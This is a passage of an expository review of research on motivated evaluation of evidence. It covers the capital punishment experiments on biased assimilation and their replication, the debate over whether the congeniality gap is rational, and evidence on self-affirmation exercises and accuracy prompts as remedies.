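# Debiasing interventions against motivated evaluation of evidence

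## What motivated evaluation of evidence is and how it is measured

Motivated evaluation means judging the quality of evidence partly by whether its conclusion is welcome. For example, a rater might be asked how well a cited study supports the claim that the death penalty deters murder. Journal reviewers, fact-checkers and people who check the sources an AI system gives for its answers make similar judgements. Most raters will already have a view on the death penalty, and some will hold it strongly. Evidence is congenial when the rater already favours its conclusion and uncongenial when the rater opposes it. Psychologists use the term biased assimilation for rating congenial evidence as stronger than uncongenial evidence that is just as good.

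Researchers have tried several remedies. They have had people write about something they value before seeing any evidence (self-affirmation), or reminded them to think about accuracy. They have asked people whether the same study would have seemed as good if its results had been the opposite, or how an opponent would read it. They have also told people they would have to justify their ratings to someone else. Testing these remedies requires a measure of the bias, and the usual one goes back to an experiment with Stanford undergraduates in the late 1970s.

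### Accuracy goals and directional goals

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, and directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Kunda proposed that each goal affects which beliefs and strategies people use when they reason. People who want accuracy use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the ones most likely to produce it.

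Kunda argued that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer and give up the conclusion they want when they cannot build one. For example, a student who hopes for academic success may recall past successes more readily than past failures and feel justified in an optimistic forecast, without noticing that they could also have recalled evidence for a pessimistic one. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this state of mind.

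Nearly every study has some real weakness in its sample or controls, so people can find valid faults in evidence they dislike and believe they are being objective. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. A rater who does this may make only true criticisms but is still biased, because they look for flaws on only one side.

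According to Kunda's reading of the evidence, wanting to be accurate reduces bias only when people have a better way of reasoning, recognise it as better and can recall it when they need it.

### The capital punishment experiment

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the experiment that most later researchers copy or dispute. Guess and Coppock (2018) reran it, and the online appendix to their paper, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, contains the original protocol and ratings.

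Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm and consistent opinions, 24 in favour of capital punishment and 24 against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion so that neither side had the better method overall.

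For each study in turn, the students first read a card that gave only the result and reported how much it had changed their views. They then read a second card that described the method and criticisms of it. On scales from −8 to 8, they rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was. They then wrote a short essay explaining their ratings and reported again how much their views had changed.

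In the rerun, Guess and Coppock used the same format with updated materials. One of their invented reports compared ten pairs of neighbouring states and found more murders in the death-penalty state in eight of them. Critics objected that another ten pairs might have given the opposite result, and the fictional researchers replied with a second set, in which the death-penalty state had more murders in seven of the ten pairs. Guess and Coppock recruited their participants in 2014 through the online labour market Mechanical Turk. Of these, 118 saw one study on each side, as the Stanford students had. Fifty of the 118 favoured capital punishment and 68 opposed it.

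The bias in either experiment comes down to one number, the congeniality gap. For a rater *i* it is

$$G_i = \bar{C}_i - \bar{U}_i$$

where $\bar{C}_i$ is the rater's mean rating of congenial evidence and $\bar{U}_i$ the same rater's mean rating of uncongenial evidence of equal quality. A gap of zero means that the rater treats both sides alike. The average gap for a group is the difference between its two mean ratings, so the published means are enough to compute it. These are the ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study:

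| Experiment and camp | Congenial study | Uncongenial study | Congeniality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues, proponents (24) | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| Lord and colleagues, opponents (24) | −0.3 | −2.1 | 1.8 |
| Guess and Coppock, proponents (50) | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
| Guess and Coppock, opponents (68) | 2.25 | −0.56 | 2.81 |

The appendix lists the opponents' differences as −1.8 and −2.81 because Guess and Coppock subtract the anti-deterrence rating from the pro-deterrence rating in both camps. Subtracting the uncongenial rating from the congenial one makes all four differences positive.

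Averaging the two camps' gaps with equal weight cancels out any real difference in persuasiveness between the two studies. If the pro-deterrence study were a little more persuasive, the proponents' gap would widen and the opponents' would narrow by the same amount. The average gap is 2.45 points in the original and about 3.0 in the replication, or 15 and 19 per cent of the 16 points between the ends of the scale. The gap is also largely unaffected by how harshly participants rate studies in general. Averaged over all four cells, the online participants' ratings were more than two points higher than the Stanford students', but their gap was only about half a point larger.

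### Biased ratings without polarised beliefs

Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart, and this conclusion became more famous than their first. After reading both studies, proponents of capital punishment reported having moved 1.5 points towards it, and opponents 1.7 points away from it. The online participants reported larger shifts in the same directions.

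Guess and Coppock object to the inference because the original experiment had no control condition, so nobody knows what the students would have believed without the mixed evidence, and because the students themselves estimated how far their beliefs had moved. The replication was part of a larger experiment designed to fix the first problem. It randomly assigned each of 686 people to one of six pairs of reports: two finding deterrence, two finding the reverse, two inconclusive, or one of the three possible mixtures. At the end, participants rated their current belief about deterrence on a seven-point scale.

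Proponents and opponents of the death penalty both moved toward the evidence they read. Replacing two anti-deterrence reports with two pro-deterrence reports raised belief in deterrence by about one point in each group. A mixed pair, compared with two inconclusive reports, also shifted both groups in the same direction, by roughly 0.3 points each, though the estimate for proponents could be due to chance. The first replacement shifted support for the death penalty itself less, by 0.68 points among proponents and 0.23 among opponents, using the corrected figure in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Neither of the estimates used to calculate the opponents' figure differs reliably from zero. Across this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. Guess and Coppock caution that an average shift toward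 the evidence does not rule out that some individuals moved away from it.

A large Austrian survey found the same split between ratings and beliefs on another subject. Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, gave 662 students two invented summaries, one finding that violent video games increase aggression and one finding no effect. Students who already believed in the effect rated the first summary higher, and sceptics rated the second higher. When asked how their views had changed, both groups reported becoming a little surer. But when Greitemeyer asked for their belief again, the gap between the groups had shrunk from 3.4 to 2.7 points on an eleven-point scale. Some of that shrinkage is probably a statistical artefact, because Greitemeyer grouped people by their first answer and extreme first answers tend to drift back towards the middle, but the repeated answers still show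 little sign of polarisation.

Other studies have found some polarisation. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reported that attitudes on affirmative action and gun control hardened, especially among people who began with the strongest views. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) concluded that polarisation after mixed evidence is real but infrequent. Even where it occurs, polarisation would not prove bias, since *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) argues that it is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

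A remedy can affect two separate outcomes. One is the congeniality gap, the difference between the scores a person gives to equally good studies on opposite sides. The other is what the person believes after seeing the evidence, compared with what they would have believed without it. People can mark a study down and still shift their beliefs toward its conclusion. For anyone who collects ratings, the first outcome is the one that matters, because the score is recorded whether or not the study privately persuaded the rater. Evidence that a remedy changes beliefs therefore does not establish that it narrows the gap.

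### Effect sizes and advance plans

A gap of 3 points on a scale from −8 to 8 cannot be compared directly with a gap of 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two means by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The result is a standardised effect size, written *d*, or *g* after a small correction for sample size. In Greitemeyer's study, believers rated the congenial summary 4.71 on average and the uncongenial one 3.21, with standard deviations of 1.23 and 1.13. Dividing the difference of 1.50 by the average standard deviation of 1.18 gives a *d* of about 1.27. For the sceptics, *d* is about 0.63. As a rule of thumb, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

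Two effect sizes are comparable only if they use the same divisor. When each person rates both studies, some researchers divide by the spread of the individual differences instead, and the believers' 1.27 then becomes about 0.85 with no change in the data. The effect of a remedy is the difference in gap between people who received the remedy and people who did not. It is usually much smaller than the bias itself, and it determines how many raters a trial needs.

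Researchers preregister a study by filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in a dated record before they collect data. Readers can then tell which tests were planned and which were chosen after seeing the results. Guess and Coppock preregistered their experiments on capital punishment and gun control. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the study for publication before the data exist, so a remedy that fails is published as readily as one that works. Registered reports therefore deserve more weight than older experiments when the two disagree about a remedy.

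### Whether the gap is a bias at all

Someone who has good grounds for a belief may reasonably doubt a study that contradicts it. For example, a chemist who reads that water boils at 60 degrees at sea level would suspect a faulty thermometer. A meta-analysis by Peter Ditto and colleagues statistically pooled 51 experiments on American liberals and conservatives. Both groups, to about the same degree, rated otherwise identical information as more valid when it suited their politics. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected in 2019 that this could be ordinary rational updating.

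An example with invented numbers shows why the objection is partly right. Suppose a rater is 90 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder. The rater also thinks that 70 per cent of studies are sound and reach the correct answer nine times in ten, while the rest are flawed and are right only half the time. Under Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence), a study that reports deterrence has a 79 per cent chance of being sound, and one that reports no deterrence has a 46 per cent chance. This produces a large congeniality gap even though the rater's wishes play no part in the calculation.

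The reply by Ditto and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, turns on which quantity people are judging. Bayes' rule has two inputs:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds express what the person believed beforehand. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more probable the new result is if the claim is true than if it is false, and Ditto and colleagues roughly equate it with the perceived validity of the information. Prior belief properly affects the conclusion, but it should not also determine the weight of the evidence, because a person who weighs every study by how well it fits their existing belief cannot learn that the belief is wrong. The meta-analysis therefore left out experiments that measured only general attitudes and kept those in which people judged the information itself.

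The invented rater's case partly supports this. A report of no deterrence has a probability of 78 per cent if the death penalty does not deter and 22 per cent if it does, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. That ratio does not depend on the rater's prior, so an opponent of the death penalty with the same opinion of studies in general should arrive at the same figure. The rater's confidence that the death penalty deters should drop from 90 to 72 per cent, even though the rater suspects that the study is flawed. Two reasonable people may therefore disagree about whether a study is sound but should still agree about how strongly its result bears on the claim. A form that asks how well a study "was done" leaves more room for honest disagreement between camps than one that asks how far its result supports the claim.

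Ditto and colleagues also point to cases that the rational account seems to explain poorly. People have accepted an ambiguous ballot mark as a vote for their own candidate and rejected the same mark as a vote for the opponent. They have judged a dirty campaign trick to be worse when the other party used it. In a survey of 401 Americans, 98 per cent called it bias to rate a study's methods more favourably when it supports one's politics. The survey gives some indication of how the public would view such ratings, but it cannot establish whether they are rational. Ditto and colleagues concede that relying on prior belief can be reasonable when people know little, as when they follow a trusted party's view of an unfamiliar policy.

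A rating scale alone cannot settle the matter, because an invented deterrence study has no known correct score. Researchers can identify errors in the congenial direction when they know the right answer, such as which items are true or which of two data tables supports the claim. Such designs also measure discernment, meaning how well people distinguish strong evidence from weak, separately from how strict they are overall. A remedy may make people rate all studies more harshly without making them better at telling good ones from bad. A Danish experiment, discussed under accountability, has a known right answer.

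*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes one such design, which deals with the problem of surprising results. The researcher first asks for a person's median guess at some number, the value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The person then receives a message of uncertain reliability stating that the truth is above that guess, or below it. Either message would be equally unsurprising to that person, so neither gives any reason to doubt its source. People still tend to trust the message that supports what they want to believe. The design is unrealistic, however, since hardly any evidence that a rater meets takes this form.

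Another approach is to measure belief and desire separately. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which people said both whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of an invented study, some without knowing its result. Prior beliefs and desires both contributed to the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues note that the separation is imperfect, since people may believe something partly because they want it to be true, or want it to be true because they believe it. They add that when people grade the same evidence differently according to their standpoint, this is a problem for everyone who relies on the grades, even if each grader is reasonable.

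### When motivated reasoning occurs

Hutmacher and colleagues regard the basic effect as robust because researchers have reproduced it across many topics and designs. What triggers it is much less clear. One view is that people reason towards a conclusion when the subject touches their identity. A coffee drinker who dismisses a study on the harms of coffee may be protecting a pleasure or their self-image as someone who enjoys coffee, and the two motives are hard to tell apart. Researchers also disagree about what to measure in advance. A person's attitude to the specific issue is the more direct guide, while broader loyalties such as party explain why the same people resist evidence on several unrelated issues. But predictions based on party would be wrong for a conservative who favours climate policy. An organisation that wants to know which evidence each rater finds congenial would do better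 to ask raters about the claim itself.

Choosing raters by their style of thinking currently looks unpromising. Some researchers have found less bias among people who reason well or keep an open mind, others have found that able reasoners are better at defending what they already think, and a few recent studies have found no stable personal differences. In the preregistered study *Mind over bias* (2025), 504 people in Britain rated nearly 5,000 news messages between them. The links between motivated reasoning and cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first intuition, were probably small. If there was a link on political topics, it was that people who reflected more were less biased.

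Motivated evaluation may depend more on the situation than on the person. Little and Nunnari tested for it using the principle that a rational learner should reach the same final belief whichever of two pieces of information comes first. In their first experiment, people read about American ballot propositions and learned, either before or after reading the reasons for and against, which party's politicians had endorsed them. Participants showed the familiar pattern of finding reasons that suited their prior view more persuasive. But an endorsement from their own party had no more effect on their voting intention when it came before the reasons than when it came after, so party loyalty did not seem to have biased their reading of the reasons. In the second experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposition, with their side picked at random. When they learned their side only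 after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent.

Both experiments measured voting intentions, so they are only indirectly relevant to evidence ratings. Still, the first situation resembles that of a rater who simply grades a study, and the second resembles that of a rater who knows from the outset which verdict to defend.

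## Self-affirmation before the rating session

Self-affirmation is a writing exercise that raters usually complete before seeing any evidence. It takes about ten minutes, and its subject, such as friendship or a sense of humour, is unrelated to the claim they will judge. In small experiments with American students, people who had done the exercise were often more receptive to evidence against their views. A later pooled analysis of eleven political experiments found almost no effect, although only one of them asked people to rate a piece of evidence.

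### Why an unrelated essay might change a rating

The psychologist Claude Steele set out self-affirmation theory in 1988. It assumes that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and that this self-image rests on many things, including friendships, work, talents and political convictions. Evidence against a conviction therefore threatens part of the basis for that self-image. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, give the example of people who cling to the belief that the death penalty deters murder because the belief supports their identity as conservatives. When they criticize a study that found no deterrence, they protect both the belief and their self-image.

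According to self-affirmation theory, people can also restore their self-worth by drawing on another part of their lives. Someone who has just remembered being a good friend should feel less threatened by admitting that an unwelcome study is sound, and so should judge the evidence more on its merits.

Not every theory predicted that self-affirmation would reduce bias. According to the simplest form of cognitive dissonance theory, the discomfort comes from the clash between belief and evidence, and thinking about friendship does nothing to resolve that clash. In older research on persuasion, people with high self-esteem were harder to persuade, which suggested that boosting self-worth might make people more stubborn.

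### The exercise and its control version

In the usual version, people rank a list of about eleven traits and values, such as creativity, athletics, social skills and relations with friends and family. They then write about the one they ranked first. Cohen, Aronson and Steele asked participants for three or four occasions when their top choice had mattered to them and made them feel good about themselves, and then for a short story about one of those occasions. This took up to 13 minutes. Researchers leave out any item related to the topic of the evidence, so the list for a study of capital punishment did not include religion.

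Some researchers ask control participants to write down everything they ate and drank in the past 48 hours, and others ask them to write about why a value they ranked near the bottom might matter to somebody else. Cohen, Aronson and Steele chose the food list for their first experiment because students tend to turn almost any writing about themselves into self-affirmation.

### The experiments on capital punishment and abortion

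The analysis of the first experiment included 72 undergraduates with strong views on capital punishment, 47 in favour and 25 against. The experimenter told them it was a study of memory. After writing the essay or the food list, they read an invented four-page report that argued against their position and was modelled on the materials of Lord and colleagues.

The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but for two groups of similar size the published test statistic *F* and its error degrees of freedom *df* yield an approximate one:

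$$d \approx 2\sqrt{F/df}$$

Here *F* was 7.10 with 63 degrees of freedom, so students who had affirmed themselves responded more favourably, with a *d* of about 0.67. The formula tends to overestimate *d* slightly, because the test first removes variation due to other factors, such as which side a person was on.

That score was the average of the answers to seven questions. Three were about the report's authors (how reasonable, how well informed and how politically slanted they seemed), and four were about capital punishment and the report's effect on the student's attitude to it. None was about the quality of the research. The students' general attitude to the death penalty changed by about the same amount in both groups.

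A second experiment, with 80 Stanford students, used praise instead of the essay and came closer to measuring how people rate evidence. Everyone took a test of "social perceptiveness", and the experimenter told half of them that they had scored in the top 5 per cent. The students then rated how convincing the uncongenial report was on a seven-point scale. The praised students gave it 4.70 and the others 4.13. This difference (*d* of about 0.46) just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nearly all of it came from the women, which may be an accident of a small sample. Attitudes did shift this time. Among the praised students, 62 per cent moved at least two points towards the report, compared with 40 per cent of the rest.

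In both experiments, people read only uncongenial evidence, so the exercise may have made them judge anything they read more favorably. Cohen, Aronson and Steele addressed this in a third experiment, the only one of the three that measured a congeniality gap. They gave 64 Stanford students (38 pro-choice, 26 pro-life) the transcript of an abortion debate. After reading it, the students did the writing exercise and then rated both debaters on six qualities, such as how informed and how biased they were.

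Students in the control group rated the debater on their own side 1.74 points higher than the opposing debater on a nine-point scale. In the affirmed group, the gap was 1.00. The reduction corresponds to a *d* of about 0.59, but this figure is not directly comparable with the other two because it is based on the spread of the students' difference scores. Affirmed students rated the congenial debater 0.41 points lower and the uncongenial one 0.33 points higher than control students did. General leniency would have raised both ratings. The researchers count only the drop for the congenial debater as statistically reliable, but the two changes are so similar in size that there is little reason to treat them differently.

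Almost all of the reduction occurred among pro-choice students, whose gap shrank from 2.35 to 1.03. Among pro-life students, it shrank only from 1.13 to 0.97. The paper prints both pairs in the opposite order, but only this order reproduces the overall averages. With so few people, the difference between the camps may be due to chance.

### Identity and the goal of being rational

Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007), in *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, argued that the exercise helps only when people have the threatened identity in mind. They recruited 43 students who described themselves as patriotic. Half wrote the affirming essay, and half wrote about a time they had failed to live up to their most important value. The students then filled in a questionnaire of statements almost anyone would accept, either about standing up for one's values or about being rational. Next, they read an article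 arguing that American foreign policy had helped create the conditions for the attacks of September 11, 2001. They answered ten questions about how convincing and valid it was, what its author was like and whether its main claims were true.

Two more experiments, both with pro-choice students, measured willingness to compromise. In one, 35 students negotiated with a trained assistant, who posed as an opponent, over a bill to restrict abortion. Some had first listed what they truly believed the bill should contain. In the other, 39 students wrote an opening proposal for an imaginary negotiation after reading either that good negotiators stand up for their beliefs or that they make reasonable compromises. Each effect size below is the difference between the published means divided by the square root of the error variance.

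| Outcome | What people had in mind | Affirming essay | Essay on a failure | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the article (1 to 9) | Their convictions | 6.40 | 5.22 | 1.08 |
| Rating of the article (1 to 9) | Being rational | 5.70 | 5.96 | −0.24 |
| Concessions in a live negotiation | Their true beliefs | 7.43 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| Concessions in a live negotiation | No reminder | 4.45 | 5.56 | −0.51 |
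| Restrictions accepted in a proposal | Standing firm | 10.23 | 8.05 | 0.81 |
| Restrictions accepted in a proposal | Compromising | 7.91 | 11.11 | −1.20 |

Only the first two rows concern the evaluation of evidence. The large estimate of 1.08 is imprecise, because each group had only about eleven people, and the published statistics imply a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.0. Part of the difference may also come from the comparison group's essay, since writing about a personal failure may have made people more defensive.

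The second row is closer to a rater's situation, since rating instructions normally ask for objectivity. When the students had rationality in mind, the exercise made no detectable difference, and thinking about rationality did not remove the bias. In a pilot study with patriots and critics of American policy, an experimenter in a white lab coat introduced the task as one of rational judgement. Patriots still rated the article lower than critics did, whether or not they had affirmed themselves. The difference disappeared only when people wrote the affirming essay and the experimenter wore a small American flag pin. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest affirming people and then reminding them of their partisan identity. That would be risky on a rating form, because the evidence comes from two small samples.

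The last row shows that the exercise can backfire. Students who had just read that good negotiators compromise offered less after affirming themselves. The researchers think affirmation weakens the influence of whatever identity a person has in mind, including that of a cooperative person. If so, raters who take pride in being fair might become less careful about fairness after writing about something else they value, although none of these experiments tested that.

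### Eleven political experiments with almost no effect

In 2018 Benjamin Lyons, a communication researcher, asked colleagues for their unpublished experiments on self-affirmation and politics, whatever the results, and included every one they offered. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2022) reports eleven experiments by eight teams, with about 8,300 participants in total. The thirteen earlier political studies it lists as background had about 2,100. A call for unpublished studies probably attracts those that didn't find the expected effect, but journals have long favoured those that did, so the collection corrects for that existing bias.

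According to the theory, the exercise should help only people who feel threatened. Lyons and colleagues therefore estimated how much it changed the link between an outcome and a trait such as strength of partisanship, with every outcome rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Across all the experiments, the pooled change was 0.00, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.011 to 0.006. One of the 23 separate estimates was clearly distinguishable from zero. It came from 122 Republicans who had seen a graph of global temperatures, and it suggested that the exercise made strong Republicans less likely to hold mistaken views about global warming. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 23 estimates.

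How much these results show about rating evidence depends on what the experiments measured. Five of the experiments, with 6,444 of the participants, showed people no evidence. They measured belief in conspiracy theories, attitudes to climate change, views on immigration and, in two cases, feelings about the political parties. Another five, with 1,420 participants, presented a news story, a graph or a short text and then asked what people believed about topics such as jobs, insurgent attacks in Iraq or the risks of biofuels. As the first section explained, beliefs can change while ratings stay biased, and ratings can become less biased while beliefs stay the same.

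Xiaoquan Zhao's experiment, with 455 participants, was the only one in which people rated what they had read. The appendix by Lyons and colleagues describes the procedure. Students in a research methods class recruited members of the public, who wrote about a personal trait, a political value or, in the control group, a fruit. They then read an article saying either that climate change is real or that it is mostly hype, and rated it on 16 items covering credibility, quality and how much they liked it. For each article, the writing exercise changed the link between party and rating by 0.02, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14.

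However, the exercise had little bias to remove, because party barely predicted the ratings even in the control group. In a separate analysis of the 129 Republicans, scores for the two articles differed by about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the interval for the exercise's effect included both eliminating that difference and doubling it. Zhao's experiment also has little influence on the pooled figure, which gives more weight to more precise estimates. Its standard error was about six times that of the conspiracy survey, so it receives roughly a thirty-sixth of that survey's weight.

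The pooled result is therefore good evidence that the exercise does little to reduce the influence of party on political beliefs and feelings, but weak evidence about ratings. The evidence from earlier successful studies is not much stronger. Nearly all of their results depend on an interaction, meaning that the exercise worked only for some people or in some circumstances, and these differed from study to study. Lyons and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tried to replicate any particular interaction. Such results can also be fragile. In three experiments that Binning and colleagues published in 2015, the *p*-values (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect) were 0.050, 0.047 and 0.043, all close to the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

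Some much larger replications tested whether self-affirmation narrows gaps in school achievement, with mixed results. Effects on pupils' marks are a poor guide to how adults will judge unwelcome studies. Reavis and colleagues (2017) ran a more relevant test, pairing self-affirmation with an article correcting the myth that the measles vaccine causes autism. The exercise did not increase the intention to vaccinate among parents with negative attitudes to vaccines, and may have reduced it.

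### Whether a threat was present, and when people did the exercise

Defenders of the theory can reply that self-affirmation protects people against a threat, so it should do nothing when there is none. This is a reasonable objection to the five experiments that showed people no unwelcome evidence. Lyons and colleagues accept that researchers may need to create a threat deliberately, citing Ferrer and Cohen (2019). But they also answer that merely mentioning the parties brings partisan identity to mind, that strong partisans find many political questions threatening in themselves, and that the earlier successful studies had not manipulated threat either.

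The defenders' own account of the 2007 results makes the objection harder to sustain. Affirmation had worked in the capital punishment experiments of 2000, even though nobody had reminded the students of their identity. To explain this, Cohen and colleagues proposed that partisans normally have their identity in mind already when they encounter a message on their issue, and stop thinking about it when they focus on rationality. If so, the strong partisans in the pooled experiments should have had their identity in mind, which is the condition under which affirmation helps.

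Searching for the right conditions may also be futile. Lyons and colleagues cite Olsson-Collentine and colleagues (2020), who found that effects seldom vary much between settings when the average effect is zero. The dispute is hard to settle with the existing data, because researchers usually don't check whether the exercise affirmed people, for fear that asking would itself affirm them. So when an experiment fails, it is unclear whether the theory was wrong or the essay did not affirm anyone.

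The defenders can less easily blame timing for a failure like Zhao's, where people read the article straight after the essay. In the capital punishment experiments people did the exercise before reading, and in the abortion debate they did it afterwards, just before giving their ratings. Cohen, Aronson and Steele argue that people defend their beliefs both while they read and when they later think back on it, and that affirmation can reduce the defensiveness at either point. If so, the exact timing should not matter much. Their account also doesn't settle how long any benefit lasts. The students judged one report or one debate soon after writing, whereas a rater may work through dozens of sources in a session.

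### Raters who know what the exercise is for

Researchers usually disguise the self-affirmation exercise, often by presenting it as a separate study. In *Affirmed Yet Unaware*, Sherman, Cohen and colleagues (2009) tested what happens when they don't disguise it. They recruited 91 people on trains taking fans to San Francisco Giants games. These people read an article arguing that baseball should not celebrate the home-run record of Barry Bonds, the Giants' star, because of his alleged steroid use. They then rated the article's validity and its author's objectivity and intelligence, and said whether they would like to read a book about the allegations.

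The researchers estimated that keen fans scored the article 3.40 out of 9 on average in the control group and 5.21 after affirming themselves. A third group did the same exercise beneath a line of large print telling them that it was designed to make them feel better about themselves and increase their self-esteem. Keen fans in that group scored the article 4.49, so the increase over the control group was about 40 per cent smaller. But the third group as a whole did not differ reliably from either of the others, so the experiment cannot show whether the disclosure weakened the exercise's effect or made no difference.

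Another experiment in the same paper measured 83 students' unrealistic optimism about health, the tendency to think oneself less at risk than the average student. Optimism averaged 0.49 points after the usual values exercise, 0.83 without it, and 1.04 among students who were told that the researchers were studying how the exercise might influence health beliefs. This supports the idea that awareness matters, but the students estimated their own risks rather than rating evidence.

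Sherman and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that people try to correct for influences they notice. In a telephone survey, respondents said they were happier on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. The second is that writing about a friendship to feel better makes the friendship seem like a means to an end, and so less affirming.

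The participants in these experiments did the exercise only once. Raters who wrote about their values before every session would soon connect the writing with the ratings, and might well learn its purpose from colleagues or published instructions. If knowing the purpose does weaken the exercise, its benefit would probably shrink with repetition. An organisation could try to keep the purpose secret, but it would then be misleading its raters about a procedure meant to change their judgement.

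## Accuracy prompts and payment for accuracy

An accuracy prompt is a brief message or question that draws attention to whether content is accurate. It takes seconds, compared with ten minutes for a values essay, and an organisation can use it openly. In experiments on social media, prompts make people slightly less willing to share false headlines. They may add little when people rate evidence, because those people are already judging its accuracy. Payment for correct answers has a larger effect. In experiments with American partisans, it narrowed the gap between judgements of congenial and uncongenial claims by roughly a fifth to a third. However, payment requires questions with known answers, and it may change people's answers more than their beliefs.

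### The inattention account

Accuracy prompts came out of research on why people share false news. One explanation is that people care more about whether a story suits their side than whether it is true. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, favour the explanation that people often don't think about accuracy when they decide what to share. When researchers ask people to judge accuracy, they can be quite good at telling true headlines from false ones, and most say it is important to share only accurate news. Yet many are willing to share headlines they would have recognised as false if asked. If inattention is the cause, reminding people to think about accuracy should help, even though it teaches them nothing new.

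In the most commonly tested prompt, participants rate the accuracy of one headline on an unrelated topic before the main task. In other versions, they say how important it is to them to share only accurate news, read that most other people think it very important, watch a 30-second video, or read a few tips on spotting false news. Researchers also combine these prompts. In *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (2024), participants read that more than 80 per cent of American adults think it very important to share only accurate content, then rated the accuracy of a false headline about a newborn named after an emoji.

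### Effects on sharing

Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 experiments their group completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. People saw true and false headlines about politics or COVID-19 and said how likely they would be to share each one, usually on a six-point scale. Converted to a 0-to-1 scale, the control participants' ratings averaged 0.341 for false headlines and 0.396 for true ones. Among participants given an accuracy prompt, the averages were 0.309 for false headlines and 0.404 for true ones.

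Prompts increased sharing discernment, the difference between people's average willingness to share true and false headlines, by 72 per cent. The percentage is high mainly because the difference was small without prompts. The improvement was about a fifth of a point on the original six-point scale. Most of it came from false headlines, which people who saw prompts were 10 per cent less willing to share than the control group was.

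Pennycook and Rand included every relevant experiment regardless of its result, so selective publication cannot explain the effect. But one research group ran all the experiments, and the results varied a good deal.

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, independently repeated one of the COVID-19 experiments. Their first 701 participants showed no effect. The replication programme required a second round of data if the first one failed, and across all 1,583 participants discernment rose slightly, by 0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale (95 per cent interval 0.003 to 0.027). Discernment was 2.8 times as high with the prompt as without it in the original experiment, and 1.4 times as high in the replication. The replication may still overstate the effect, because Roozenbeek and colleagues did not correct for testing the data twice.

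They also found a reliable effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, although the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. To settle the question, researchers who disagreed about it analysed the data together in an adversarial collaboration. Their paper, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel et al., 2024), covered 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and reported 70 versions of the analysis. Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70. In half of the analyses, the size of the effect depended significantly on partisanship, and the single-headline prompt worked better for Democrats than for Republicans.

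The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes the replicability of accuracy prompts as "somewhat mixed" and cites a study in which they had no effect on American conservatives and Spanish far-right voters.

The prompts also have small effects on real behaviour. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, ran two randomised trials of advertisements reminding people to think about accuracy. In the Facebook trial, which had 33,043,471 participants, seeing the advertisement reduced the probability of sharing misinformation in the next hour by 2.6 per cent among users who had shared some in the previous week. The Twitter trial had 75,763 participants and showed them three advertisements a day for more than a week. Active users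 who had previously shared misinformation became 3.7 to 6.3 per cent less likely to share low-quality content. Such reductions may be worthwhile across millions of users, but an organisation with a few dozen raters could not detect them.

### When people are already judging accuracy

These experiments and trials measured what people share or would share, whereas a rater's task is to judge. A form that asks whether a study supports a claim already directs the rater's attention to accuracy. The most common accuracy prompt is a single rating of this kind, so a rater who has graded three sources has in effect received the prompt three times.

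The way prompts seem to work is another reason to expect little from them here. Pennycook and Rand found that the less accurate a headline seemed to people, the more a prompt reduced their willingness to share it. The correlation across headlines was 0.77, and Roozenbeek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57. This suggests that prompts lead people to act on a judgement of accuracy they already hold or can easily make. A rater who wrongly believes that a congenial study is sound has no better judgement to act on when reminded to be accurate.

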